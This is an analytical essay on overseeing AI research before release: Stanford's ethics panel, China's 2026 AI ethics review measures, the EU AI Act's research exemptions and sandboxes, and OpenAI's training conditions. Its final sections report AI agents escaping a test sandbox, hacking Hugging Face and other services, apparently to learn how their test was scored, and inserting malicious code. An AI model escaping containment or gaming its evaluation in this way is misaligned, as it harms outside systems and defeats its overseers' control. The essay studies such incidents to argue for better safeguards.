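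The first phase, business understanding, has four tasks. Suppose a railway company wants software to reduce the number of people travelling without tickets.

1. The developers establish the business objective. The company wants to recover lost fares by using station cameras to pick out likely offenders.
2. They assess the situation, listing the staff, data and money available, and test the objective against the seven requirements. Secretly watching every passenger conflicts with privacy, so they change the objective to predicting which trains need more inspectors. They check that they have the resources to make the predictions explainable, and include the costs to passengers in the cost-benefit analysis.
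3. They turn the objective into data goals and test those too. An acceptable objective can still lead to unacceptable use of data. If the plan sorts passengers by ethnicity, it fails on fairness and the developers must revise it.
4. They write the project plan. During this phase they should also analyse who has a stake in the system, or involve those people directly.

Each ethical test of the objectives has four possible outcomes. If the objectives meet the requirements, the developers carry on. If the objectives are inherently incompatible with the requirements, the developers should end the project. If changes could make them compatible, the developers make those changes. If the result is unclear, Brey and colleagues tell the developers to proceed cautiously and keep monitoring.

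That last instruction could end up applying to most difficult projects. Given Collingridge's dilemma, an honest answer at this stage will often be "unclear", and the project will go ahead. Monitoring then helps only if someone is willing to stop the work later, after the company has spent more on it. Brey and colleagues give the job of applying the guidelines to a manager or, preferably, an ethics officer. Either would work for the organisation that wants the system, whereas Stanford's panellists review other people's projects.

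Ethics by design has the advantage of revisiting ethical questions as the system is developed. Stanford's panel does most of its work before the project starts, although Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers for a short update in their annual grant reports.

### Guesswork, box-ticking and companies

A panel that reviews a proposal is judging a technology that doesn't exist yet, so some of its concerns will be guesswork. Guston (2025), in *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response*, argues that the usual risk analysis, which multiplies a hazard by its probability, doesn't work for emerging technologies because nobody has data on their effects on society. But he also thinks that discovering many of the specific risks requires close inquiry by people from several disciplines, which is roughly what Stanford's panel attempts.

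The panel can be useful without making exact predictions. Its most common concern is bias, a familiar problem that researchers can reduce when they choose their data. The objection that the panel is guessing is stronger when the harm is new or depends on how millions of people use a product. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the panel "will not be an oracle". A post on i2Insights (2026), a blog about research, recommends more rounds of review for projects whose risks change over time, and lighter review for low-risk work. That seems sensible, though someone still has to sort the projects at the start, when they know least about them.

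Some engineers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed worried that fear of possible harm would keep people from studying important questions. The founders reply that researchers remain free to find money elsewhere. This is a fair defence of academic freedom, but it also means the panel can't stop a dangerous project if another funder will pay for it.

Ethics review can also become a formality. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain that some scientists have come to see it as a "tick box" exercise, and propose adding a review after the research. Their paper is mainly about research on people, but one participant in Stanford's programme similarly called the last round of replies "busy work".

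Another participant had the opposite experience. The panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet doesn't necessarily mean a greater change in sea level, and the panel accepted this without insisting on a plan. That kind of judgement isn't possible with a standard form or a panel that has too many proposals to read. Magnus called scale the programme's biggest challenge, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, which might halve the professors' workload.

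A medical researcher told the evaluators that a human-subjects board would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, but that Stanford's panel faced no such consequences. The researcher doubted that a panel without such accountability should have much authority over funding. The panel consists of professors, and the founders acknowledge that they had not yet included members of the affected communities. The process can therefore improve a project's ethics without showing that the project is socially acceptable.

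The programme's most serious weakness is that it doesn't reach companies. In April 2026, HAI awarded 29 teams seed grants worth $2.17 million (Stanford HAI, *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking*, 2026). The companies that build frontier models spend far more than that on a single model and don't need a university's money.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require the review before granting something else its researchers want, such as permission to hire. For a frontier model like Heron, the obvious choice would be chips, which executives could withhold until a panel had examined the proposal. Microsoft has run a research ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies, so companies can do some version of this. But the executives would choose the panel, and they could overrule it or abolish it when a competitor pulled ahead.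 Only a legal duty would prevent them from skipping the review, and China imposed one in 2026.

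## Compulsory ethics review: China's 2026 measures

In China, a team developing AI that may pose ethical risks must submit its project to an ethics committee, whoever funds it. Ten government bodies set out the procedure in trial measures issued in March 2026 and published in early April. A committee can refuse a project before it begins or stop it later. As of early December 2026, the government appears to have published no example of either.

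### From the 2022 opinions to the 2026 measures

The requirement began as Communist Party policy. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by the American research centre CSET, 2025). In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules for all fields of science, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (translated by CSET, 2025). These rules require organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas, so some AI developers already had this duty before 2026. The rules also created a second review, by outside experts, for the riskiest work. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*,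 Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) single out this second review as an innovation.

The final text of the 2026 measures, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and others, 2026), adapts those general rules to AI. The ministry explains in *《人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）》解读* (2026) that the measures refine the scope, the application papers and the points reviewers should examine. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the measures don't cover. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, chair of an expert committee on ethics in the industry, who called the measures "an important extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system.

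In a draft published in August 2025, the ministry asked organisations to set up committees only "where conditions permit". AI Safety in China noted in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the final version omits this phrase. The drafters also removed respect for intellectual property from the list of ethical principles and added privacy. Applicants still have to state where their data comes from, but nothing in the final text specifically prompts a committee to ask about copyrighted books.

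### The scope and the high-risk list

The measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They also apply to any other work for which Chinese law requires an AI ethics review. They cover companies, universities, research institutes, hospitals and people who work alone. They set no minimum model size and, unlike Japan's 2017 draft, do not exempt closed laboratories.

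The measures do not cover work without such risks. A team making a weather model run faster on old chips, for example, would probably not need to apply. The measures also do not cover research abroad or, apparently, in Hong Kong. They apply "within the borders" of the People's Republic, which means the mainland only, according to a translator's note in CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

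Under the 2023 rules, researchers first assess the risks of their own project, using a method their committee supplies, and apply for review if they find that the project falls within the scope. This is a weak point because researchers can miss risks. Stanford's panel often raised ones that researchers hadn't mentioned, and a Chinese team that overlooks a risk may never bring its project to the committee.

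Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The ministries can change this list as needed. It currently focuses on influence over people and physical danger. It doesn't mention models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or models that carry out AI research themselves. An AI agent that can break into computer networks might count under the third item, because the Chinese word for safety (安全) also means security, but a developer could argue otherwise. Even if the list doesn't cover these projects, they would still need the ordinary review.

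### A persuasive model at a provincial university

Suppose a team at a provincial university wants to train a model that persuades people to get a flu vaccination. The model will infer each person's worries from what they have written online and generate a message that addresses them. The same technique would also work for spreading a rumour or running a political campaign, so the project belongs on the high-risk list.

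The project leader sends the university's committee three sets of papers. The first is a research plan that covers the aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended product and expected users. The second assesses the ethical risks and explains how the team will monitor them, limit them and respond in an emergency. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If papers are missing, it has to list all of them at once.

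The committee must have at least seven members, including some from other organisations. At least five members, who together cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, must attend the meeting. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members present, so if only five attend, four must agree.

They examine six matters:

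- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks. More vaccinations count in its favour. The committee has to weigh them against the danger of building a general tool for manipulation.
- Fairness: whether the team chose its training data and designed its model reasonably, with measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation". A model that learned only from young city dwellers might mislead elderly villagers.
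- Controllability: whether the model copes with unusual conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. The staff should be able to stop the messages if the model begins to invent medical facts.
- Transparency: whether the team reasonably discloses the model's purpose, logic and risks. Here the committee might insist that every message identify itself as the work of a machine.
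- Traceable responsibility: whether logs record what happened to the data and the model at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data, in this case people's posts and what they reveal about their health.

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes and a second review, or refuse it. It must explain a refusal. In complicated cases, it can extend the deadline if it sets a new one. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires another review after the changes.

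Because this project is on the list, a favourable decision is only preliminary. The university next applies to the provincial authority, or to its ministry if it is directly under one, which sets up a panel of at least five experts in the field, in ethics and in law. Nobody on the university's own committee may join the panel. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. Under the 2023 rules, it must also take account of the needs of technological development in China, which could encourage leniency towards a project the government considers important.

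The panel replies within 30 days, and the university's committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. If both reviews take the full time, the team waits about two months. A team that disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The appeal goes to the same committee, which makes a reversal less likely.

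After approval, the committee checks on the project at least every six months, or every 12 months for work that isn't on the list. The project leader must report any change in the risks. If the team later decides to use its model to build support for a new tax, for example, the committee would have good reason to treat this as a major change, which would require a fresh review and another expert panel. The committee can also suspend or end the project.

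### Quicker reviews and service centres

A committee can use a simplified procedure when the risks are no greater than those of daily life, when a team makes a small change to an approved project without worsening its balance of risks and benefits, or when a follow-up review covers a project that hasn't changed much. The chair appoints two or more members to decide. If they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse, the case goes to a full meeting.

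The emergency procedure is for events such as an epidemic, when a hospital might urgently want software that decides which patients to move into intensive care. This software could be on the high-risk list, in which case the committee would normally have 36 hours to finish its review before the experts began theirs.

| Type of review | Who decides | Usual time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
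| General | At least five committee members | 30 days | At least every 12 months |
| High-risk list | The committee, after an expert panel has checked its first opinion | 30 days for each review | At least every 6 months |
| Simplified | At least two committee members | 30 days | The committee sets the frequency |
| Emergency | The committee, with outside advisers if needed | 72 hours, including 36 hours for the committee's part if the project is on the list | Closer than usual |

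An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, can send its projects to a service centre. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres within existing institutions and must supervise them. The centres need full-time staff and can offer training and advice. A centre may carry out either the first review or the expert re-examination of a project, but not both. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, has signalled that it may establish one, according to AI Safety in China.

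The centres make the duty less strict than it first appears. Although the drafters removed the words "where conditions permit", a company that has failed to create a committee can still lawfully obtain a review from one of the centres. That seems sensible for a small company, and a centre with many clients may be more willing than an internal committee to turn one of them down.

### Penalties and the 2026 pilot

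The measures contain no penalties of their own. Officials are to investigate violations and punish them under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The likely penalty is therefore clearer for a project that also breaks one of those laws, for instance by misusing personal data, than for a company that handles its data properly but never applies for a review.

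Organisations must register their ethics committees and high-risk projects on a national platform, submit yearly reports, and provide a channel for complaints about violations. But the measures don't require anyone to publish a committee's decision, so the transparency is mostly towards the government.

The ministry began a trial of the system on June 1. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry chose provinces and other regions that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. Each region was to nominate one or two cities. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports that the provincial authorities had until November 30 to carry out at least three expert reviews. The pilot was also meant to produce more than five standards and a database of ethical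 risks. The ministry checks progress monthly and has promised publicity, favourable policies and funding to the regions that do best.

These targets measure activity, and a city can hold three expert reviews and help write a standard without changing any project. Officials competing for funding also have little reason to publicize a refusal. A database of cases would be more informative than the targets, provided the ministry lets outsiders read it.

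At a press conference on August 26 where vice-minister Xin Guobin spoke, the ministry said that several cities were carrying out reviews, according to 成都商报 (Chengdu Business Daily) in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). The 新京报 (Beijing News) report, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), gives no figures on projects reviewed, changed or refused. The pilot ended only days ago, so the lack of results is not yet suspicious, but without them nobody outside the system can tell whether the reviews have changed any research.

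### Early review that reaches companies

The best argument for the Chinese system is that, as at Stanford, reviewers see the plan before the work starts. In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026), Wu Qi, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, says the measures aim to replace general principles with oversight from start to finish. Geopolitechs compares the follow-up reviews to medicine regulation because approval can be withdrawn if the risks change.

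Unlike Stanford's review, the Chinese system also covers companies. If a Chinese company had proposed a model like Heron, it would have had to describe its algorithms and data to a committee that included a lawyer and an ethicist. If the model could sway public opinion, as a good chatbot probably can, outside experts might also have reviewed the proposal.

However, a project can skip the expert panel if it is subject to China's registration or approval rules for algorithmic recommendations, synthetic media or generative AI services, provided those rules already include ethical requirements. The ministry presents this exception as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It could exempt the products with the most users, including many of the best-known chatbots, while a university team with no plans for a public service would still need the panel. Because the other rules govern services, the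 government's check on exempt projects may also come close to release instead of at the beginning.

Even the internal review may be too slow for a frontier model. A company can train one in months, so it could finish between two annual follow-ups. The committee would then depend on the project leader to report new dangers, and the leader is often the person who most wants to continue. The application papers cover the expected uses of a product, but not specifically how the company will use an unfinished model in its own research.

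### Independence, public order and cost

Most committees belong to the organisation whose work they review. The measures require organisations to protect their committee's independence, and the 2023 rules require members with a conflict of interest to withdraw. But the organisation provides the committee's staff, offices and money. The rules don't set the number of outside members, and because decisions need a two-thirds majority, a single outsider can't block a project. The expert panel is a better safeguard, but it covers only listed work that doesn't fall under the exception for registered services.

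Another problem is that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions, according to Liu Jurong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, who also said that researchers must actually follow the approved plan (*AI与伦理*, China Science Daily, 2026). Liu was talking about medicine, where committees have had much longer to learn, so AI committees may well be worse at first. Two Chinese institutes are preparing standards on risk assessment, procedures and the skills reviewers need, and AI Safety in China expects such details to determine how much the measures achieve.

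A more basic objection concerns the phrase "public order", which appears in the definition of the scope and so helps decide which projects need a review. CSET summarised the draft as requiring committees to confirm that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", and the final version keeps the phrase "public order". A model that helps residents organise a petition against a polluting factory can mobilise people, as the vaccination project can, but it might also embarrass officials, and a cautious committee could refuse it for that reason. None of the six review criteria mentions freedom of expression.

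The concern with persuasion is still legitimate, because a model that finds each reader's weak point could do real harm under any government. But the same rule can protect people from manipulation or protect the government from criticism, and without published decisions outsiders can't tell which it is doing. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a project is socially acceptable. The measures encourage public participation in connection with ethics education, but give the people a project would affect no part in its review.

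The burden will fall most heavily on small teams. A start-up with ten employees can hardly assemble a committee of seven with the necessary specialists, so it will need a service centre, and the measures contain no rules on fees. They do provide for more support for small companies, and they allow organisations working on a joint project to recognise each other's reviews. Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, argued in Zhu's report for matching oversight to the level of risk and tolerating careful innovation. The simplified procedure partly does this, but even harmless projects require the paperwork if they fall within the measures' scope. The European Union avoided much of this burden by exempting research from its AI Act.

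## Research exemptions and supervised testing: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly as a product. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act usually lets a team plan, train and test a system in the laboratory without seeking permission, whereas a Chinese ethics committee can refuse a project before it begins. Most duties under the Act begin when the system reaches real people.

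### Two exemptions and where they stop

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption has no time limit, so a laboratory can use such a system for years. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, including commercial work, on any system or model until it reaches the market or enters service.

The lawmakers explained both exemptions in recital 25, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs. They wanted the Act to support innovation and "respect freedom of science", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

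A developer can lose either exemption without selling anything:

- A university team builds a model that recognises emotions in faces, purely to study how people express them. Article 2(6) covers this. The team then posts the model online beside its paper, and anyone can use it for other purposes. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that lawmakers did not draft the Act with this common practice in mind, and that it can apply to the researchers. The Act's separate exemption for open-source software might not help, because it leaves out high-risk systems, and emotion recognition is on the high-risk list.
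- A company trains software to rank job applicants and tests it on old applications. Article 2(8) covers this until the company's own personnel department starts using the software on new applicants. The Act counts a developer's own use as putting a system into service.
- A start-up builds software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. It can test the software on old records under Article 2(8). If it tries the unfinished software in a waiting room, the exemption no longer applies, because Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions.

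The exemptions don't suspend other laws. Article 2(8), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to follow "applicable Union law". A team that collects personal data for training must therefore comply with data protection law from the start.

### A triage tool in a regulatory sandbox

The start-up with the triage software could apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Joining is voluntary. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016.

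The start-up sends its proposal to the national authority, which has three months to decide. The Commission adopted common rules for sandboxes on November 10, 2026, and the Norwegian legal site Europalov reproduces their recitals in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). The authority considers how new the system is, what legal questions it raises, how it would benefit the public and how much regulators could learn from it. It can also limit participants to the number its staff can handle. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs. Applicants can appeal a refusal.

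The two sides then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, methods, timetable and safeguards. Testing of the triage software might begin with old cases. The software could then run alongside the nurses in one hospital, without influencing their decisions, before anyone relied on it.

The start-up also needs patient records, which hospitals collected to treat people, not to train software. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse such data for certain projects in the public interest, including public health, if anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be good enough. The start-up must keep the records in an isolated environment, restrict access to them and delete them at the end. It can't use them to make decisions about the patients they describe. The data protection authority helps supervise this part of the project.

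During the tests, officials give advice and look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software keeps ranking elderly patients too low and the start-up can't correct it, the officials can suspend the testing or end it permanently. Few other parts of the Act give an authority such a clear power to stop development work, but it applies only to companies that chose to take part.

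In return, the authorities can't fine participants for breaking the AI Act if they keep to the plan and follow official guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. But participants remain liable for damage. A patient whose condition worsens because the start-up's software put her at the back of the queue can still seek compensation under the ordinary rules. This seems fair, because a company that fears a fine may hide a problem from officials, but a patient harmed during the test shouldn't have to bear the loss.

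At the end, the start-up can request written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Neither document approves the product, but the bodies that later check it should take both into account, which may speed up their work. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* lets the public read the exit report only if the start-up and the authority both agree. A company whose system failed could therefore keep the report private, and another developer might repeat the mistake.

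### Real-world testing and consent outside a sandbox

The start-up could instead run its own trial under Article 60. It would first send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the trial can normally go ahead. The start-up must register the trial and finish it within six months, with one possible six-month extension. Qualified people must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions.

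Article 61 requires informed consent. Before the trial, the start-up must tell each patient the trial's purpose, its length and any likely inconvenience. It must also explain that the patient can refuse to take part, and how to ask for the AI system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. The start-up must record the consent with a date and give the patient a copy. Patients can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted.

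Testers can go without consent only in law enforcement, and only when asking for it would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must not negatively affect its subjects, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the start-up would presumably have to exclude some of the people for whom triage matters most.

A new Article 60a, added in 2026, allows member states to permit similar trials of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. It carries over most of the conditions, including consent, but not the requirement that people can reverse the system's decisions. The omission is understandable because physical actions such as a car's swerve cannot be reversed. Consent is also less useful on a public road because pedestrians, unlike passengers, can hardly give it.

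### The new dates and the first results

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the Act. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
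| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for real-world testing outside a sandbox | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| At least one sandbox for each member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

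On paper, a company now needs approval and consent to test a recruitment tool on applicants, but it can sell the same tool until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It can keep selling the tool without meeting them after that date unless it significantly changes the design. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, still apply, but the AI Act gives the company little reason to run a careful trial first.

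The delay also reflects how few sandboxes exist. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. Marcelin identifies Spain as the only country with one in August 2025. Its sandbox opened that year with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish AI agency drew on the experience to publish guidelines in December. Those guidelines may well help other developers, but they aren't evidence that supervision made any of the 12 systems safer.

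There is more experience with sandboxes in finance, where studies suggest that they reduced legal uncertainty and attracted investment, according to Marcelin. These are benefits for companies. For AI, it matters more whether officials find faults that the developer would have missed. Marcelin also warns that countries may give their authorities unequal resources, and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. The Commission's common rules should reduce that risk, but they don't provide experts to authorities that lack them.

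The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to open a sandbox for the whole EU. The sandbox would accept systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so the company behind Heron, the imaginary frontier model, could apply with a product based on it. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority, however.

Sandboxes in other fields may become more permissive. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, December 4, 2026) reported that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes and that participants may receive temporary exemptions from legal requirements. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The AI Act is stricter, since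 its sandboxes remove the fines but leave the requirements in place.

### The Code of Practice before release

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did that year, must show compliance by other means.

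The Code also covers the development of a model intended for the market. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes the relevant commitments. If Heron's developer signed the Code, it would have to assess risks across the "entire model lifecycle", including during training, and test whether Heron could automate AI research, which the Code lists among the sources of systemic risk. The developer could continue developing, using or releasing Heron only if it found the risks acceptable.

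The developer would also write a report for the AI Office describing how it had used Heron, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report would outline how the company planned to develop Heron over the next six months and whether it would use other AI systems to do so. Few other safeguards in the EU rules give officials this much information about what happens inside a frontier company.

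The commitment on acceptable risk is the most demanding. Read literally, it obliges a signatory to stop training a model that has become too dangerous. But the signatory defines acceptable risk in its own safety framework. The Commission's express powers to restrict or withdraw a model concern models on the market, so it would struggle to halt a training run. And if a company abandoned Heron before release, it might never have to account for how it trained the model.

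Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission can now demand access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

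### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act would apply if the company never released Heron but used it to build a coding assistant for its own engineers, some of whom work in Paris. Pistillo calls the question open and sets out the arguments on both sides. California's law, by comparison, expressly covers risks from internal use.

The main argument for coverage has two steps. First, the Act applies to developers that put an AI system into service in the EU, which by its definition includes supplying a system "for own use", so the coding assistant seems to qualify. Second, under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, giving the assistant to the Paris engineers also brings Heron under the Act.

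The Commission's guidelines also support this reading, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The Act also applies when people in the EU use the output of a foreign system, so it might apply if Heron did research in California and the Paris office used the results. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

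The opposing case also rests on the wording. Article 2 mentions putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Few people would describe giving employees a tool as placing it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself adds that the duties should not apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Judges can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

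That last exclusion implies that some internal uses do count. The exclusion fits if the engineers use Heron to summarise meetings, but if Heron writes much of the code for a chatbot that the company sells, its work looks essential to a product.

The hardest case is a model that helps to design its successor. Its developer might call this scientific research and rely on the exemption in Article 2(6). But recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the Act defines neither. Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, which classifies research by its scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research is done in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, while making chips run more efficiently for the next commercial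 model would not.

Pistillo recognises that scale is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. EU data protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including privately funded work. But a frontier company generally builds a successor to sell it, so "sole purpose of scientific research" seems a poor description. The argument for covering Heron is therefore stronger than the argument against when Heron works on future products and staff in the EU use it. If the model, its users and its output all stay in California, the Act probably doesn't apply under any interpretation.

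### The case for regulating uses

The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Facial recognition software can sort holiday photographs or track protesters, and an official reading the training plan may be unable to tell which it will do. A rule about tracking protesters addresses the harm directly without restricting photo sorting. It also avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers can wait until they know how people use the technology.

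Researchers can also make AI safer by studying things that would be unacceptable in a product. A team that wants to detect deceptive models may need to train one. If the team had to wait months for permission, companies might release more capable models before anyone knew how to test them for deception.

Freedom of research also has value apart from its results. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it. A government that licenses research gains power over which questions people may ask, and the phrase "public order" in China's measures already creates that risk. A licence would also take up a far larger share of a university group's budget than of a frontier company's.

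### Harm before there is a product

All of this assumes that research stays in the laboratory, but the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 showed that it doesn't always. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has cited cases from that summer of agents escaping their environment and inserting malicious code.

The Act does not cover such an accident well. It defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer that meant to keep its test isolated could argue that it was never testing in the real world, even though its agents got out. Article 2(8) might then exempt the test. Laws against computer intrusion would still apply, but they mainly deal with break-ins after they happen and do not specify how a developer should isolate an experiment.

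Unlike Japan's 2017 exclusion for closed laboratories, Article 2(8) doesn't depend on how secure the laboratory is. A developer can rely on it whether its test runs on a disconnected machine or on a network with a path to the internet.

Outside AI, the EU already regulates research on material that could escape the laboratory. Under a 2009 directive, laboratories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms must assess the risk and use suitable containment, even if they never intend to sell anything. Scientists can still choose what to study, but they must take stricter precautions when the risk is higher.

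A similar rule for AI could require secure isolation and prompt incident reports once a model reached a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. A small model built to study deception would remain exempt. Such a rule seems better than requiring a permit for all research. It would still be hard to apply, because developers may discover a dangerous ability only after training, and some agents need internet access to learn their tasks. The EU has no such rule yet, so developers decide how secure their training and tests should be.

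## Safety conditions for training: OpenAI after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the isolated environment built for the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused parts of its training twice and set stricter conditions for it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, and guidelines from September allow any one of several senior leaders to veto a training run. But OpenAI wrote these conditions and decides for itself whether it has met them.

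### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents bypassed their isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November over the incident.

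Testers have good reason to reduce safeguards in such a test, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless whatever its abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, judging by tests it ran afterwards. That is reassuring for its customers, but it also means that outsiders had less protection from a private test than from a public product.

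### What "High" and "Critical" require

Safety frameworks use capability thresholds to set in advance how much protection a model needs. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared three companies' frameworks and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" threshold, and AI Lab Watch quotes several of these in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is High in self-improvement if its effect, relative to what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, equals giving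 each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, according to the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also minimise the risks during development, whether or not it ever plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

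- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

The stricter rule makes sense because withholding a model from release protects people only from its users. OpenAI identifies two ways a Critical model could cause severe harm: a criminal could misuse it, or it could take an unauthorised action on its own. The second can happen in the laboratory, long before the model is released.

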